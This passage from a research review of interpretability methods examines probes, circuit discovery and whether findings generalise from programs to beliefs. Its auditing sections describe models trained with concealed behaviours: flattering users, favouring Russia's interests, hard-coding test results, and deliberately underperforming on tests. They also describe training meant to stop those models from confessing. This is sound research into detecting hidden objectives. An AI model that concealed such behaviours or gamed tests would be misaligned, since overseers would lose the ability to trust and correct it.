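| Docstring completion | 11% | 34% |

Chen and colleagues instead suggest that the stricter objective keeps edges that have little to do with the task. Both interpretations may be true, since a circuit that must reproduce everything the model does on a prompt is more constrained but also explains a broader behaviour than choosing a name.

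The replacement activations also affect how much ACDC's circuits vary between runs. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times at the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visits the attention heads. With activations from other prompts, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them (29%). With zeros, 302 of 6,951 did (4%).

Hadad and colleagues strengthen the requirements the most. They prove that a circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a continuous region around a sample of inputs, whereas most studies check only the sample. To do this, they feed the circuit and the network the same input and use a verification program to prove a limit on the difference between their outputs. On small image classifiers, circuits found by sampling stayed close to the network throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the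 dataset. Circuits certified by the verification program always do, and they are only slightly larger. But finding one took about 50 minutes on one dataset, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling, and current verification programs cannot handle large language models.

A proof of this kind rules out circuits that work only by luck on the sampled inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is unique. In the five-component network, *v₁* alone and the pair *v₂* and *v₄* both match the full network on every possible input. Hadad and colleagues can also require that a circuit keep working whatever values the components outside it take. If those values may come from several inputs at once, both small circuits fail, because the outside components no longer cancel.

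In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and redundant pathways may operate only on some inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits if they can't narrow the choice to one. It also suggests describing the network more coarsely, so that redundant parts count as one. In the network with two copies of the input, this would mean treating *A* and *B* as a single variable. A researcher could then correctly say that the network uses its input, without having to choose between the copies.

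## Carrying results over to domains without ground truth

Suppose a researcher has a way of training probes that reliably finds variable types in code models, and she now uses it to find out whether a chatbot believes the statement it is making. She has no answer key for beliefs. Her reason to trust the new probe is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method recovers known variables in programs.
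2. Beliefs resemble program variables in every respect that affects the method.
3. So the method's findings about beliefs deserve about as much trust as its findings about programs.

Experiments on programs can establish the first premise. The second premise has to hold for each method separately, because a difference that ruins one method may not affect another.

### How program variables differ from beliefs

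A running total in a program has an exact value, so an interpreter can change it from 7 to 6 and compute what the model should then answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that, without some form of controlled supervision, nobody can verify most claims about what a model would have output under a different intervention. An interpreter provides that supervision for programs. But a belief can be partial, and nobody can calculate what a chatbot should write if it believed a statement a little less. A vague prediction, such as "the answer should become less confident", can easily come true for the wrong reason.

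Program facts also tend to leave clues in the text, like the digits in `m = 417`. A method that relies on such clues will look better on programs than on beliefs. Researchers who study beliefs often introduce new clues when they create labels, for example by instructing a model to lie, and a probe trained on that data might detect only the instruction.

Programmers agree on what an integer is, but many concepts outside programming have no agreed description. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" needs a masculine or feminine article. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would suggest a bias about professions, or for "male", which would not, and no example from that data can distinguish the two.

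Most networks with a known mechanism are tiny, but size may matter less for simple directions in activation space. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved three tools between 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters: a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, a direction for correctness, and a sentiment probe. They used only unlabelled prompts to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, and how well the tools worked after the move depended on the choice of prompts. These findings are encouraging for results from small models, although the map would also carry over a mislabelled direction. If a "correctness" direction really tracks how hard a question is, it will probably do the same in the larger model.

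Superposition is mainly a problem when carrying over results from constructed models. InterpBench models have too few features for superposition to be necessary, whereas pretrained code models presumably have plenty of it. How tightly the features are packed may also affect which method works best, since different kinds of SAE did better in the two planted-feature experiments.

### How often the variable exists

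In most tests on programs, the variable is there to be found, because the researchers chose programs that contain it. In another domain, most of the candidates may not be real. Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it reports 80% of the real variables, and a false-positive rate of 10%, meaning that it also reports 10% of the candidates that aren't real. The share of its reports that are right is

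```
sensitivity × base rate
  / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))
```

where the base rate is the share of candidates that are real. For 1,000 candidates:

| Real variables | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one in five) | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 20 (one in fifty) | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The method is the same in both rows. A more sensitive method would hardly help in the second, since finding all 20 real variables would only raise the share of reported variables that are real to 17%. To restore that share to 67%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. Negative results become more reliable when real variables are rare. In the second row, only 4 of the 886 candidates the method does not report are real, compared with 40 of 760 in the first.

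This calculation assumes that the two error rates stay the same in the new domain, which may not hold. Sensitivity will fall if the model stores beliefs in a form that a linear probe can't read, or spreads them over more tokens than the probe covers. The false-positive rate depends on which wrong candidates the method is tested on. Vasson and colleagues' probes, for example, still accepted most of the variables whose role an edit had removed. Wrong candidates that closely resemble real ones might be much more common among beliefs. If sensitivity fell to 50% and the false-positive rate rose to 20%, only 10 of 206 reports in the second row, or about 5%, would be right.

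### Does failure on an easy model predict failure on a hard one?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in InterpBench's small models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models either. This more modest claim requires failure to carry over to larger models, but not success.

The argument works if the small models are easier in every respect that matters to the method. InterpBench models are small and simple, but they also have tiny gradients, which may explain why plain edge attribution patching did badly on them yet came close to the best methods on GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder that failed on InterpBench might also do better on a model with enough features to separate.

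*Pando* makes the same argument about its own benchmark. Its researchers trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of ten listed facts. A language model then sees ten of a copy's decisions, guesses the rule and predicts the other 90. In some runs it also gets the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the results for copies that were not trained to explain their decisions. The last column is the F1 score for naming the facts the tree uses.

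| Tool | Decisions predicted correctly | Right facts named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens, which reads early activations as if they were final | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

The two gradient methods clearly helped identify the right facts, and the other tools made little difference. These results don't contradict those from InterpBench, because edge attribution patching scores connections inside a network, while these tools score parts of the prompt. But a researcher who had given up on gradient methods after InterpBench would have missed the best tools here.

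*Pando* also explains why the other tools did badly. Their scores depended very little on whether the decision tree used a fact. Some depended mostly on which fact was being scored, and others on almost nothing systematic. Whether the tree used a fact accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% for the tools that don't use gradients. This resembles the difference between a variable that can be decoded from a model and one that the model uses.

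*Pando* concludes that methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to manage real audits. However, the setting may not be favourable to sparse autoencoders. The experiment used sparse autoencoders from a public collection that existed before the researchers trained the rules into the model, so these autoencoders may have no features for the rules.

Researchers therefore need to find out why a method failed on an easy model before they count the failure against the method in general. For InterpBench, they could stop training earlier, while the gradients are larger, and run edge attribution patching again. If the method still failed, the worst-case argument would be much stronger, although stopping early would also make the model's mechanism a little less certain.

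### Which correctness signals survive a change of programs?

Researchers can test the second premise on a small scale by fitting a method to one kind of program and grading it on another. Campos and colleagues did this in November 2026 with models that judge programs they have written. They tried to predict from each model's activations both whether its verdict is right and whether the program is correct. They changed either the programming language or the benchmark, switching from the competition problems of LiveCodeBench to the more practical tasks of BigCodeBench.

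The scores below are for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each is the chance that a signal ranks a positive case above a negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. "Confidence" is the probability the model gives to its verdict, or to "Yes" when the target is the program. The subspace is the one that Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) found to control the verdict.

| Target and signal | Same language | New language | Same benchmark (LiveCodeBench) | New benchmark (BigCodeBench) |
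|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Verdict: probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Verdict: probe on subspace | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Program: confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Program: probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Program: probe on subspace | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The verdict probes became useless on the new benchmark, even though the model was the same and both benchmarks consist of Python programs. The causal subspace worked well in a new language but had no such advantage in the other model, gpt-oss-20b. Predictions of program correctness transferred better: the probe scored 0.66 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on that benchmark.

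This better transfer seems to come largely from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem in a new language, every method ranked a correct program above an incorrect one only 58% to 64% of the time. In the same language, a probe on Qwen3-Coder's activations from before it wrote any code scored 0.89, as high as a probe on its activations while it judged the finished program. A signal about the problem can help decide what to test, but it doesn't represent whether a particular program works.

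Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, found a similar signal in a smaller Qwen model on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The probe scored 0.88 before the model had written anything. Prompt length alone scored 0.66, and the probe still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations. So length isn't the main explanation, but difficulty might be, because the tasks range from easy to hard. Testing the probe within each of the benchmark's difficulty tiers would help settle this.

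In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probes were trained to detect from an agent's activations whether its program passes its tests, or fails fewer than at the start. They scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on the set of tasks they were trained on and 0.04 to 0.09 lower on the other set. Task difficulty may contribute here too. On one set, a probe could still predict whether the program would pass its tests 50 steps later, with a score of about 0.60, which we would expect if the activations partly reflect how hard the task is.

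The probe for whether the code compiles failed to transfer in either direction. The paper attributes this to imbalance, because nearly all the programs in one set compile but only about half of those in the other do. Training on the imbalanced set can leave a probe with too few compilation failures to learn from. But imbalance doesn't explain why the probe trained on the balanced set failed on the other, since this kind of score doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. The compilation failures may differ between the sets, because the balanced set includes languages the other lacks, such as C++ and TypeScript.

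Chen and colleagues offer a detector that doesn't need the right answer for the program it judges. In the last quarter of the model's layers, it compares the results of their two tests, the linear probe and the paste into a prompt without the code. The score is

```
ρ = (1 − h) × (1 − δ) × a
```

where *h* is the model's uncertainty about the digit, *δ* is the difference between the two sets of probabilities (both scaled from 0 to 1), and *a* is the share of layers at which both tests favour the same digit. With *h* = 0.2, *δ* = 0.1 and full agreement, ρ is 0.72. With *δ* = 0.4 and agreement at half of the layers, it is 0.24. Across models and tasks, ρ separated the programs on which the model reached and kept the right answer from the rest with a score of 0.85.

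The detector that Chen and colleagues call ground-truth-free uses probes trained on programs with known answers, so it would work without an interpreter only on programs similar enough to those. It can also fail when both tests produce the same wrong digit. Comparing it with the model's ordinary output confidence would show how much the detector adds.

### Truthfulness probes

Truth is the kind of variable people most want to detect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model simple factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False".

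They broke the activations down into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these once by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's and once by how strongly a small change in the feature affects the model's answer. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Still, most of the features that match the probe best are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to.

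Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that were only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features only on the probe's list had a larger effect on the probe's reading, so they weren't simply inactive. The shared features' larger effect on the answers is unsurprising, because Tiwari and colleagues had chosen them partly for that expected effect. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half.

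Even the shared features may not represent truth. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model's answers did not become more accurate. A model that follows the instruction to deceive answers "False" when it believes a statement is true, so removing that belief should, if anything, produce more "True" answers. The result fits features that mean "answer True" at least as well as features that mean "this statement is true". With a program, the researchers could have chosen inputs where the two descriptions predict different answers and used an interpreter to compute both.

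### Models with planted behaviours

Models in which researchers have planted something less precise than an algorithm fall between programs and real beliefs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hard-coding the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible. They then trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

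An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

Tools that read or change activations helped only with some kinds of training:

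| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating good refusals | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing it | Imitating good refusals | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents describing it | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing it | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

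Testing the tools only on the first kind of model would have made a researcher too optimistic about the other three, even though all four had the same underlying model and behaviours. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow training of this kind leaves traces that are easy to read, so all four may still be easier cases than a behaviour that emerges by itself.

The tools' failures also had different causes. For the model that hard-codes test results, a sparse autoencoder found a good clue, features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general coding questions. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, as the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agents followed these false leads.

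AuditBench can't provide the false-positive rate needed for the base-rate calculation, because every model has a planted behaviour and the scoring doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses out of ten. Researchers could estimate that rate by including models with nothing planted and letting the agent answer "none". They would also have to account for the quirks the original Llama model already had.

Earlier auditing games used human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in one game from 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately performed badly on tests.

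### Games with a known state

Variables in games are defined as precisely as those in programs, but the text may not state their values. A transcript of an Othello game lists only the moves, and the rules determine from those moves who holds each square. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* notes that researchers have decoded the board from a model trained on such transcripts, and that similar work exists for chess.

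The Othello work also shows that correct labels can be a poor match for how a model represents the same information. In 2023, Li and colleagues labelled the squares black, white or empty and needed non-linear probes to read them well. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Both sets are correct, but the second is much closer to how the model stores the board. Without a board to consult, a researcher who tried only the first set might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

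Some games also provide labels for plans, because researchers can check a decoded plan against the agent's later moves. A chess network represents good moves it has yet to play, and an agent for the puzzle game Sokoban encodes its planned actions up to about 50 steps ahead. Decoding these plans is slightly closer to studying a model's intentions, though the possible plans are still sequences of legal moves.

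### Checks that need no labels

Some safeguards from the work on programs apply to any model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on randomised copies of the network. This estimates, in the target domain itself, how often a method reports something that comes only from the input and the architecture. It doesn't measure how often the method reports variables that the network learned but doesn't use. It also can't estimate sensitivity, which requires some known cases, such as planted ones.

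Researchers can also write down, before an intervention, which answers should change and how. The account of how CodeLlama tracks objects in boxes is convincing partly because it predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention supports a claim about its effect over a set of prompts, such as an average change in probabilities, but doesn't show what would have happened on one particular prompt. An intervention can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Without a program interpreter, there is often no exact value to predict.

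Finally, researchers can test a finding on data unlike the data that produced it. Lee and colleagues describe a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusal that researchers had found in chat conversations but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Moving a tool between models raises a similar problem, for which Armstrong and colleagues have a score. It measures how well the prompts used to fit the map between models cover the new data. The score requires no labels, and it tracked how well the tools worked in more than 16,000 runs.

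New data can have the same flaw as the old data. A probe that is meant to detect correctness but actually detects problem difficulty will pass on any benchmark that mixes hard and easy problems. In the translation example, more text about male doctors would not clarify what the neuron represents. That would require text about female doctors or about men in other jobs.
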